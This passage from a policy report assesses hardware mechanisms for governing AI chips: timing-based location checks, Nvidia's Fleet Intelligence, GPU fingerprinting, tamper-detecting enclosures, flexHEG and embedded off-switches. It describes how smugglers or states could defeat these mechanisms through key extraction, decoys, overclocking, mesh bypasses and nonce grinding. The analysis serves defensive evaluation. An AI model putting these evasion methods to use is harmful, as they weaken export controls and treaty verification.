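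Smugglers try to deceive, but they have limited budgets and want to stay hidden. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen examined this case in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They conclude that timing tests, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, are the most practical approach. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, inspections alone never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing tests did. But the simulations compare costs and don't show how often real smugglers would defeat the test.

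CSET expects the tests to help modestly, by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs. A timing test can provide leads even when it fails to locate a chip. If 500 chips sold to a company in Malaysia all stop responding in the same week, an investigator knows to visit that company. This requires someone to keep a register of who should have each chip and update it as chips change hands. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for that.

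A state that wants to evade a treaty is a much harder opponent. It can take chips apart in its own laboratories, lay its own cables and refuse entry to inspectors, and it may not care whether it is caught. IAPS thinks such cases call for provably secure software or hardware, which no current product offers.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips would all pass. The US Department of Commerce dealt with this separately in rules on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026.

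### Nvidia's fleet software and Lucid's location product

Reuters reported in December 2025 (via The Standard) that Nvidia had built software that could use delays in communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country its chips were in. The software was part of a GPU health-monitoring service, which Nvidia's first announcement described as opt-in.

Nvidia made the service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, according to the Russian trade-press article *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds outside the United States. These companies, which specialize in renting out AI computing, are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, audits them. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-center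 GPUs, but Antipov notes that Nvidia has given no deadline for enrolling chips it has already sold.

The first of the five questions is what the builder has released. Nvidia has published the source code of the agent, the program that customers install on their servers, so they can see what data it sends. But Nvidia runs the cloud service that interprets the data, and it has not disclosed how it calculates a location or published an accuracy figure. An unnamed Nvidia official told Reuters only that the result would be on par with other internet-based services. That suggests the service estimates location from typical delays, which an owner can manipulate, rather than setting a hard limit on the chip's distance.

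No outside audit of the location feature is on record. Nvidia's H100 chip has a certificate under the current version of FIPS 140, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on it. The certificate is for Level 2, below the two levels that O'Gara and colleagues took as their model, and it doesn't cover location. It is also of little use for Fleet Intelligence, because the H100 belongs to the Hopper generation and, according to Nvidia's description, the released service supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

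That description doesn't specify an attacker or discuss physical access. It presents the service as a way to keep GPUs running, and its early users include the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Each GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and settings, which should reveal tampering with either. But the agent runs on a server the owner controls, and Nvidia mentions no comparable protection for the agent. An owner could alter the published code before installing it, and it is unknown whether Nvidia's servers would detect the change.

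Fleet Intelligence does better than Mithril's tools on the last question, because it runs on live commercial hardware at a large scale. But nobody has published an attempt to make it report a false location for a chip, so it remains at the second stage, bench demonstration.

Nvidia's lobbying also doesn't settle whether location checks are secure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes an account by Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require the checks. Foster recalled Nvidia's staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", although Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Fleet Intelligence suggests that the checks are feasible, as Foster's account implies, but they are still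 untested against hostile owners.

CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, whereas Nvidia would use its own servers to check its own customers. A foreign government would have further reasons for distrust. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which Nvidia denies having, and would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's servers as neutral under a treaty.

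Lucid Computing's location product is harder to assess because there appears to be no published accuracy figure, outside audit or account of an attack on it. Without such evidence, there is no basis for placing it above the second stage. Lucid plans to include unauthorized moves of GPUs among the attacks at its test site. The results would be the first public evidence of how well the product works against an owner who wants to mislead it.

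### If the key leaves the chip

Timing tests work only if the signing key stays inside the chip. An owner who extracts the key can put it in a cheap computer next to the landmark and ship the chip anywhere. The computer answers each challenge promptly with a valid signature, and the verifier concludes that the chip is nearby. More landmarks wouldn't help, because they would all be timing that computer instead of the chip.

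Tee and Happel (2026) take the threat of key extraction seriously in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They cite an Nvidia white paper to show that the company didn't design the confidential computing features that protect the key to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker might be able to extract the key with focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. In 2025, researchers stole signing keys from server processors with much cheaper equipment. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip and keep the chips working afterwards. That might cost more than the smuggling was worth, though a state could probably afford it.

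Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored secret. Manufacturing leaves small differences between GPUs of the same model, and earlier researchers had used these to track people on the web. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna, Durey and colleagues, 2022) told nominally identical GPUs apart by having a web page draw points on the screen. The page gave one of the GPU's execution units a slow task and the others almost nothing to do, and timed the drawing. The researchers repeated this for different units to build a profile of how fast each one was.

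In Tee and Happel's method, a GPU's many parallel processors race to update a shared counter. Each processor repeatedly tries to read the counter and add one to it, and the number it reads shows its place in the queue. The order differs from chip to chip, so the full list of numbers serves as a fingerprint. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip.

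Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer or verifier would run the function with many seeds and record the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds that it had not sent before, and the chip would have to return the right fingerprint within the expected time. A decoy with a stolen key would fail because it has different quirks.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the function 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They treated eight runs from each set of 10 as the registered record, then tried to identify the GPU from the other two runs by finding the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference.

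| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly distinct fingerprints. Tee and Happel have published their code and data, so others can check the figures or try to break the method.

These are good results for a first attempt, but the experiment was easier than the real task. Every GPU that Tee and Happel tried to identify was already among the 24 on record, so the computer only had to pick the closest match. A verifier checking for decoys has to decide whether a fingerprint is close enough to the claimed chip's record or comes from a chip that isn't on record. That requires a cutoff strict enough to reject decoys but loose enough to accept genuine chips. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints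 from the same GPU were usually much closer together than those from different GPUs, but a few varied widely.

The sample is also too small to show that errors are rare enough. The confidence interval for the two-run method includes error rates up to 1.5%. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, about the number that Fleet Intelligence covers, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes in a single round of checks.

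Timing is a more serious difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber and back. An owner who made the function run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. A 7% gain would hide a move to the other side of the world. Tee and Happel recognize that owners might rewrite the function or overclock the chip (run it above its rated speed). They don't report how much the run time varies between runs, which the verifier would also have to allow for. For the function to be useful for location, it would have to take far less time, or the verifier would have to know its fastest possible time very precisely.

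### What a fleet-scale test would add

The experiment doesn't show whether a fingerprint stays the same over time. AI chips run hot for years, and wear may gradually change the small differences in speed that the method measures. A larger test would register several thousand chips, put them to ordinary work and check them again over a year or more. It would include chips that had been shipped, switched off and restarted, and measure the same chips at different temperatures. Tee and Happel suggest that if fingerprints do drift, the verifier could model the drift or register each chip under several conditions. Either remedy might widen the range of fingerprints the verifier accepts, which would make it easier for a decoy to pass.

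The fingerprints need a separate test across driver updates. A driver is the software a server uses to control its GPU, and a new version could change how the chip schedules its work, and therefore the order in which processors reach the counter. If that changed the fingerprints, the verifier would have to register the whole fleet again after each update, when the owners already have the chips. Banning updates would avoid this but leave security flaws unrepaired.

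Registration also takes time. One check a day for five years would use up 1,825 seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, as in the experiment, the factory would need almost 12 hours per chip. The scheme's security would then depend on the verifier keeping the records secret, because an owner who obtained them could load the answers into a decoy and pass the checks without the chip.

The hardest part of the test would be deliberate imitation. A red team would try to return the right fingerprint in time without access to the chip, perhaps by simulating it or by predicting its answers from many recorded ones. The team would need the function's code, plenty of spare GPUs and several months. Nvidia keeps the inner workings of its GPUs secret, so Tee and Happel developed their function by trial and error and cannot argue from its design that imitation is impossible. They expect to need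 several rounds of attack and repair.

The proposed fallback is to have many fingerprinting functions and keep some hidden, so that an owner who had learned to imitate the known ones would still risk failing the next challenge. That could deter a smuggler who wants to avoid discovery. But the verifier can only check an answer against a recorded fingerprint, so it would have to run the hidden functions on every chip before sale, and each function would add to the hours spent at the factory.

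## Tamper-detecting enclosures for AI servers

GPU fingerprints help a verifier after an owner has stolen a chip's signing key. A tamper-detecting enclosure is meant to prevent the theft by sensing when someone opens or drills into a server and reacting before they reach the chip. It could also stop physical attacks on memory like those of 2025. Jonathan Happel, who helped develop the fingerprints, founded the startup TamperSec to build such enclosures. FlexHEG, a design for guard circuits beside the AI chip, also requires an enclosure like this.

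### How an enclosure detects an intrusion

The usual method is a conductive mesh, a winding pattern of thin wires on a flexible sheet that wraps around the electronics. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through the wires and detects a break if a drill cuts one, or a short if a tool touches two. The spacing of the wires determines the smallest hole that the mesh can reliably detect. A patient attacker may expose a few wires, solder a bypass around one section and cut through it, so makers use fine wires set in resin that tears them when scraped away. The circuit also needs a battery to continue monitoring while the server is off or in transit.

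A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can remove the need for a battery by deriving a secret key from the tiny manufacturing differences in an object. Immler and colleagues built an envelope of this kind, B-TREPID, in 2018. It works in four steps:

1. At the factory, a circuit measures the capacitances (the ability to hold electric charge) between the wires of the finished cover. They differ slightly from cover to cover.
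2. The circuit turns the measurements into a key, encrypts the secrets inside with it, and does not store the key.
3. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for cuts and shorts, measures the cover again and rebuilds the key.
4. A drilled or replaced cover gives different measurements and therefore the wrong key, so the secrets stay encrypted.

O'Gara and colleagues note that the secrets are then available only while the cover is intact. But capacitances also drift with temperature and age, so the circuit has to correct small errors, and the more it corrects, the more damage it may miss. Once the device is running, the key is in use and the circuit has to keep measuring.

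Radio sensing monitors the space inside the case instead of its walls. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues put a transmitter and a receiver inside a metal case. The waves bounce off every surface, so the received signal is a fingerprint of the interior, and a large change from the reference signal sets off an alarm. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where the work began, says the technique can protect whole systems at a lower cost than conventional methods.

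In *Can't touch this*, Götte and Scheuermann spin the mesh at high speed around the electronics. Even a coarse mesh is then hard to bypass, because the attacker has to work on a moving target and motion sensors detect if the mesh slows down. They identify the prototype's weak point as the place where the shaft passes through the mesh.

### Erasing keys, locking the device or destroying the chip

The most common response to an alarm is zeroization, which means erasing the secret keys. For a GPU, O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the chip needs to start up. Some commercial modules react less drastically. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, the company's Luna security modules lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears it or someone resets the module. Locking makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also means an attacker can target whoever is able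 to clear the lock.

Erasure has to finish before the attacker disables the circuit that performs it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, argues that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee. The developers fitted commercial destructive devices to Nvidia P100 cards, a model from 2016, and licensed specialists supervised eight bench tests. Some tests destroyed the chip, while others left it intact or had an unclear effect.

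These results don't support the talk's claim that the approach is "suitable for immediate deployment". The test set-up had no tamper sensor, so the test didn't show whether an intrusion would trigger the response in time. The developers also left for future work the containment that would let people handle the product without a license. The talk mentions no outside attackers, and the work is at the second stage, bench demonstration.

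### Heat, cables, repairs and vibration

Most existing tamper-responsive products are small and produce little heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls adapting their methods to AI chips an unsolved challenge, because cooling and fast connections between chips have to cross the enclosure wall. It adds that evidence of practical success with tamper-proofing is limited.

The most obvious conflict is between sealing the server and cooling it. A cryptographic card uses a few tens of watts and can shed the heat through a solid case, whereas Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, can draw about 10 kilowatts. Fan cooling requires large openings in the enclosure, through which an attacker could pass a probe. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, but the enclosure then has to monitor where the pipes enter.

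Cables raise a similar problem, because an attacker can tap any cable outside the enclosure without disturbing the sensors. The servers could encrypt the data that GPUs constantly exchange during a large training run, but they would have to do it at full speed. Enclosing a whole rack would keep more of the cables inside, but each repair would expose many more chips.

Repairs may be the hardest conflict to solve, because a technician opening a server looks much like an attacker. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed more than half of them to GPU problems. At that rate, 100,000 eight-GPU servers would have over 200 GPU problems a day. If a quarter of these required someone to open the server, the verifier would have to supervise more than 50 openings a day. A cover with a PUF would also need a new key each time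 a technician replaced it, and the verifier could not let the prover register that key alone.

Fans, pumps and passing trolleys make a server vibrate, and its metal parts expand as it warms up. Both can alter the capacitance of a mesh or the path of a radio wave. Engineers can make the sensors less sensitive, but then an attacker can do more before the sensors react.

Protecting only the chip would avoid several of these conflicts. In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal chips with a sensing layer bonded across the back of the silicon. The chip won't start if someone removes or tampers with the layer, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. These are programmable chips for defense, infrastructure and networking, not GPUs for AI servers. A large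 GPU sheds most of its heat through the back, so a similar layer would have to let hundreds of watts through. It also wouldn't protect separate memory modules, which the attackers targeted in 2025.

### TamperSec and the open hardware project

TamperSec has described its design mostly in recruitment material. In an advertisement for engineers, it lists sensor layers, networks of conductive traces, shielding, and firmware that measures electrical properties precisely, which suggests a mesh, perhaps combined with a physical unclonable function (PUF). TamperSec also says in the advertisement that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips", but it was still looking for people to design and prototype the tamper-detection parts.

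TamperSec has in mind an attacker who uses a focused ion beam to edit the chip's circuits. The machine works on a chip inside a vacuum chamber, so the attacker must first take the chip out of the server. That intrusion is large and slow, and would be easier for the sensors to detect than a thin needle or a quick memory swap.

In *Cofounder*, another advertisement, TamperSec says the technology has attracted interest from government bodies, philanthropic funders and AI safety researchers. Neither advertisement specifies a GPU model, describes a demonstration or reports an attack by outsiders. On their own, the advertisements are evidence only of the first stage, paper design. TamperSec may have more to show, since *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on monitoring network traffic, cites newer work by Happel on enclosures.

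The open tamper-proof hardware project is even harder to assess. Its entry in the directory of PL Network, a group of technology projects, describes open designs for GPUs and other computing hardware that would enforce policies locally and resist attackers with physical access. The entry says that the developers have demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere and have raised philanthropic seed funding. It doesn't name the developers, specify the hardware, link to any designs or mention an attack test.

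Such a demonstration may be short. The AI Security Forum (2025), which about 200 people attended in Las Vegas, scheduled one hour for its evening demo fair. The schedule doesn't list the exhibitors, and the project may have appeared at another edition. An hour among other exhibits is not enough time to attack an enclosure. If the directory entry is accurate, the project has reached the second stage.

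### What certified modules and laboratory prototypes have shown

The best evidence about enclosures comes from cryptographic modules, devices that store keys for banks and governments. FIPS 140, a standard for these modules, has four levels, and the upper two require a reaction to tampering. In the 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, a Level 3 module needs a strong enclosure and must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. An attacker who drills through a wall may leave visible damage without setting off any sensor. At Level 4, the sensors must surround the module and detect cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving from any direction. The module must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures or shut down safely, because attackers use such conditions to cause errors or to keep data in memory after erasure.

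In 1998, IBM's 4758, a card for encrypting bank transactions, became the first product certified at Level 4 overall. IBM wrapped the card's circuit board in a mesh, set it in resin and added sensors for temperature, voltage and X-rays. If the mesh or a sensor detected an attack, the card erased its keys. In 2001, the Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton showed that an insider could extract bank keys from a 4758 without touching the mesh. They exploited a flaw in IBM's banking software, which the Level 4 certificate did not cover, and IBM later fixed the flaw.

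Other certified enclosures have failed against physical attacks. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, also at Cambridge, reported that they had defeated two widely used card-payment terminals that had passed security evaluations. On one, they used a bent paperclip to reach an unprotected data line through a compartment that users could open. The terminal had tamper sensors, but none covered that route.

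Devices larger than small cards have also been certified. Fortanix has a Level 3 certificate for a key-management appliance, which leaves the factory with tamper-evident labels. The ENFORCER R1, from the Brooklyn company Private Machines, is a closer precedent. *Certificate #3932* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a Level 4 enclosure that erases its keys immediately when someone tampers with it. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* says that a related model, the SRX1, was the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4. So a working server can be put inside such an enclosure.

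The enclosure might still not work around a GPU server. The names of the R1's four hardware versions match compact server boards with low-power processors, which typically use around a hundred watts or less, about a hundredth of what a DGX H100 uses. The DGX H100 is also much larger. At about 36 by 48 by 90 cm, it has a surface of nearly 1.9 square meters, compared with 0.04 square meters for a module measuring 10 by 15 by 2 cm. A mesh around it would have more than 45 times the area in which a wire could fail or an attacker could look for a gap, and many more cables would pass through it. A certificate applies to listed versions of the hardware and firmware, so the maker of a GPU enclosure would have to start the testing again.

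Academic teams have published more detailed attack results than the AI startups have. In 2019, Immler and colleagues followed B-TREPID with a cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board, aiming for security comparable to Level 3. They made 115 covers and subjected some to physical attacks and environmental tests.

Staat and colleagues tested Anti-Tamper Radio on standard 19-inch servers, using a machine they built to push needles into them. Under ideal conditions, the radio detected a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. In a running server, it reliably detected a needle 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over 10 days. The smallest rack servers are only about 44 mm high, so a needle inserted from the top could nearly reach the bottom before it was deep enough for the reliable detection shown in these tests. The radio would probably do better against the devices used in the 2025 memory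 attacks, which are small circuit boards.

Staat and colleagues assumed that attackers could not predict how tampering would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), a follow-up, drops that assumption because a determined attacker might practice on a copy or simulation of the inside of the case. It adds a surface that changes how it reflects radio waves, which makes the right signal harder to forge. In both this project and Immler's, the developers carried out the attacks themselves. That is more than the startups have reported, but the third stage requires independent attackers.

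| Enclosure or response | What the developers showed | Hardware | Audience | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | A description of sensor layers | AI chips, model not given | Job applicants | None reported |
| Open tamper-proof hardware | Prototypes, not described | Not given | AI Security Forum and other venues | None reported |
| BSides chip destruction | Destruction without a tamper sensor | Nvidia P100 | Conference audience | None; developers' bench tests |
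| B-TREPID and the 2019 cover | Keys derived from an intact cover | Small embedded devices | Readers of published papers | The developers |
| Anti-Tamper Radio | Detection of inserted needles | 19-inch servers | Readers of a published paper | The developers |
| IBM 4758 | A finished product | Cryptographic card | Customers | Certification laboratory; Cambridge researchers, through the software |
| ENFORCER R1 | A finished product | Compact servers, no GPU listed | Customers | Certification laboratory |

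### Twenty-seven false alarms a day

False alarms are as much of a worry for enclosures as for other monitors. At one per enclosure every ten years, the daily number across a fleet of 100,000 is

100,000 × 0.1 / 365 ≈ 27

A small bench test can't detect this problem. Five enclosures running for three months add up to 1.25 device-years, and at this rate the test would have about an 88% chance of producing no false alarms. Even if each enclosure averaged one false alarm a year, or 274 a day across the fleet, the test would still have a 29% chance of producing none.

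To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no worse than one per enclosure in ten years, the builder would need about 30 device-years without a false alarm, for example 120 enclosures for three months. That is equivalent to running the 10-day radio test about 1,100 times. Reducing false alarms across the fleet to one a day would require a rate of one per enclosure in 274 years, and demonstrating that would take about 820 device-years. These figures assume that the alarms are independent, but a cooling failure or a faulty firmware update could set off hundreds of enclosures at once.

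If the enclosures respond only by locking, inspectors must make 27 extra visits a day. If they respond by destroying the chips, the fleet loses a tenth of its servers every year. At eight GPUs per server and an assumed $30,000 per GPU, that is a loss of $2.4 billion a year.

A layered response would help. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype that distinguishes two normal operating conditions from four kinds of physical attack and can recover after an alarm. But the prototype was designed for battlefield electronics, and an AI data center would produce different disturbances. A prover could also deliberately cause false alarms by shaking or overheating servers until the verifier got tired of investigating or agreed to less sensitive settings.

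### Buying time for the guards

Enclosures arguably don't need to be nearly perfect. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools, and the owner relies on a guard arriving within that time. An enclosure could similarly delay an attacker in a server hall monitored by cameras. If it turned a one-hour job into three days of work for two technicians, tampering with 1,000 servers would take 6,000 person-days, and the cheaters would have to hide all of it. This fits the view of Cankaya at MIRI that physical monitoring will remain necessary.

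Replacing hardware regularly also helps. O'Gara and colleagues put the lifetime of AI chips at around three years. If each new generation fixes the known weaknesses, attackers have to start again with each one. They also suggest using several sensors that check one another, so that disabling one sets off the others.

The argument is convincing when the prover wants to misuse many servers without being caught. As with leased models, it is weaker when the attacker wants the weights, and weaker still if the owner can take a server to a private workshop. In every case the verifier needs to know how long a skilled team with spare enclosures would take to get in undetected. TamperSec's advertisements, the PL Network entry and the BSides talk don't give a figure. A red team could produce a first estimate in a few months with a dozen enclosures, a much smaller trial than measuring false alarms would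 need.

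## Guard circuits in the chip: flexHEG and the embedded off-switch

An enclosure keeps an owner's tools away from a chip, but it doesn't check what the chip is doing. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would put a second processor inside the enclosure to check the AI chip's work against agreed rules. The embedded off-switch would consist of thousands of small locks built into the chip, which would stop it working unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission. Both designs are public, but there appears to be no finished device of either kind.

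### A processor that watches the AI chip

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding flexHEG to accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI workloads. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), from a later series for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the most detailed account of the engineering. In this design, a guarantee processor collects data about the accelerator's work, checks it against the rules and signs a certificate stating the result. The owner can show the certificate to a verifier without revealing the model, because the check happens on the device.

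The guarantee processor needs data that the owner cannot falsify. In the strongest version, it controls an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The interlock can read this traffic or block it. It also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. The guarantee processor controls the keys, so it can determine which other chips can read the data. Engineers could fit the same interlock to different accelerators without trusting their internal workings.

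The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's core, the more traffic it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for Nvidia's H100:

| Connection | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| PCIe, toward the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne therefore think outside developers should start with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. A data center can replace the card without a new GPU design, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security barrier. But the card doesn't carry NVLink traffic, such as the data exchanged among the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. At an assumed 10^15 useful operations per second per GPU, one rack could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in a year, or 2% of a limit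 set at 10^26. A network-card interlock would therefore suit rules about very large training runs better than rules about small ones. The card can also read a GPU's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake those readings.

### Counting operations across a cluster

A rule might limit the number of operations that go into training a model. A developer could try to evade it by presenting one large run as several small ones. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each interlock keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced its data:

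1. The owner restarts all the accelerators, which clears their memory.
2. Each interlock takes a new session number and sets its own counter to zero.
3. As its accelerator works, the interlock adds the operations to that counter.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log.
5. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

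The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 MB. That adds little to a transfer of several gigabytes but would be a burden on small messages, so some nodes might have to summarize the counts for whole groups.

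An owner could also try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back in as ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock would record a hash of incoming data and require either an auditor's explanation or a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

The scheme relies on each interlock having a count of the operations its accelerator has performed. The accelerator's performance counters could supply this count, but then the verifier would still have to trust the accelerator. Power use is harder to fake but gives only an approximate count. As a more general check, the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample of results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the performance of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it repeat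 about 0.5% of the work.

### Four projects and little public hardware

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects. The third would produce a compute graph, a record of every operation and data transfer in a workload, and the fourth would check that record against the rules.

| Project | Estimated work | Public sign of a start |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years | TamperSec's funding and job advertisements |
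| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing network cards, 10 to 40 to design an open circuit | A prototype that measures power use |
| Compute graph | About 24 person-years | None apparent |
| Automatic rule checks | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for harder ones | None apparent |

These figures add up to about 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal for a three-year program costing about $30 million. It would aim for technology readiness level 5 or 6, meaning a prototype that works in a realistic setting.

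Actual funding has been smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 20 person-years, half of the low estimate. Of that $4.1 million, the company Earendil was to receive $1.34 million for work on security layers and standards, Amodo Design $1.23 million and TamperSec $461,000. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled governors* lists another $500,000 for Saturn Data in 2024. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and red teams, though not only for flexHEG.

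The grants show the intended recipients but not what they built. An early flexHEG paper, *Memo* (2024), expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements, but don't name its builder or describe a test. There appears to be no public account of a flexHEG interlock or a complete flexHEG system running on an AI server, though developers may have unpublished hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still described flexHEG as a proposal.

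Academic researchers have built related devices. *ccAI* (Wang, 2025) describes a prototype that processes an AI accelerator's PCIe traffic, much as an interlock would. It is meant to keep a user's data confidential, so it doesn't have to enforce rules against the machine's owner. *WADJET* (2026) deals with authorizing whole jobs on accelerators built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

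### Thousands of locks in one chip

The off-switch ignores what the chip is computing and checks only whether it has permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of security blocks in each chip. Every block controls a small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of an address. Permission works as follows:

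1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The owner sends the nonces to an authority, such as a regulator or a group of states.
3. The authority uses its private key to sign a license for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is a fixed part of its circuit, and raises its allowance.
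5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

A stolen chip would therefore stop by itself, even in a shielded room with no internet connection. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so an owner has no signing key to extract. Disabling one block would gain an attacker almost nothing, because thousands of others would still stop the chip from computing correctly. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

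The evidence that the blocks would fit on a chip is a transistor estimate. Petrie takes 9,000 logic gates from a compact signature-checking circuit that other researchers published, and assumes four transistors per gate:

9,000 × 4 = 36,000, or about 40,000 transistors per block

10,000 blocks × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion on an H100 = 0.5%

Petrie treats this as 0.5% of the chip's area, but transistor counts are only a rough guide to area because the blocks also need wiring to carry nonces and licenses. Petrie reports no simulation, synthesis (using software to turn a circuit description into a list of gates), FPGA version or fabricated chip, and gives no power figure for the blocks.

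Some of the other estimates need more work. Petrie expects a chip to send out about 10 kB of nonces, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kB. Operators of isolated data centers might object to letting out that much random-looking data, since it could hide secrets.

Petrie also suggests an optional block without cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature method. It would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each license would have to contain the 50 bits selected by the nonce. After five years, an owner might have seen half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a typical license. Petrie calculates that this would take about a year at one guess per second. But an owner could keep requesting nonces until an easy one appeared. About one in 2,100 would select 13 or fewer unknown bits, which would take at most 8,192 guesses. At one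 second per nonce and per guess, the search would typically take less than three hours. Limiting how often a block issues nonces should prevent this, and the main design doesn't have the problem.

Having many blocks helps less against a flaw they all share. An error in the signature check could let one attack unlock all 10,000, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip. A thief with the authority's private key could also unlock every chip that accepted it, and if the authority lost its keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie's remedies include backup keys, different keys for different batches and licenses that need several parties' signatures.

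Nvidia, whose cooperation would matter most, publicly opposes kill switches because they "create single points of failure". That criticism applies more to the authority's keys than to the blocks. Chip-level licensing was still a proposal in September 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Even with a manufacturer's help, older chips would remain in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guard circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between about September 2030 and late 2034.

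### What the five questions show

| Question | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| What have the developers released? | Requirements, architecture and sample code for approving updates | Architecture and a transistor estimate |
| Who audited it? | No audit apparent | No audit apparent |
| Which attackers does it assume? | Companies and states, both covert and open | A secret $1 billion non-state project; states as a harder goal |
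| Is physical access in scope? | Yes | Yes |
| What work ran on the hardware? | None reported for a complete system | None |

Both designs are at the first stage, paper design, although the power-measuring prototype suggests that someone has built part of flexHEG. Their threat models are better than those of most existing devices. For domestic rules, Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, because it would fear whistleblowers. For treaties, they imagine attacks by hundreds of state specialists, who they think can probably defeat the best current enclosures.

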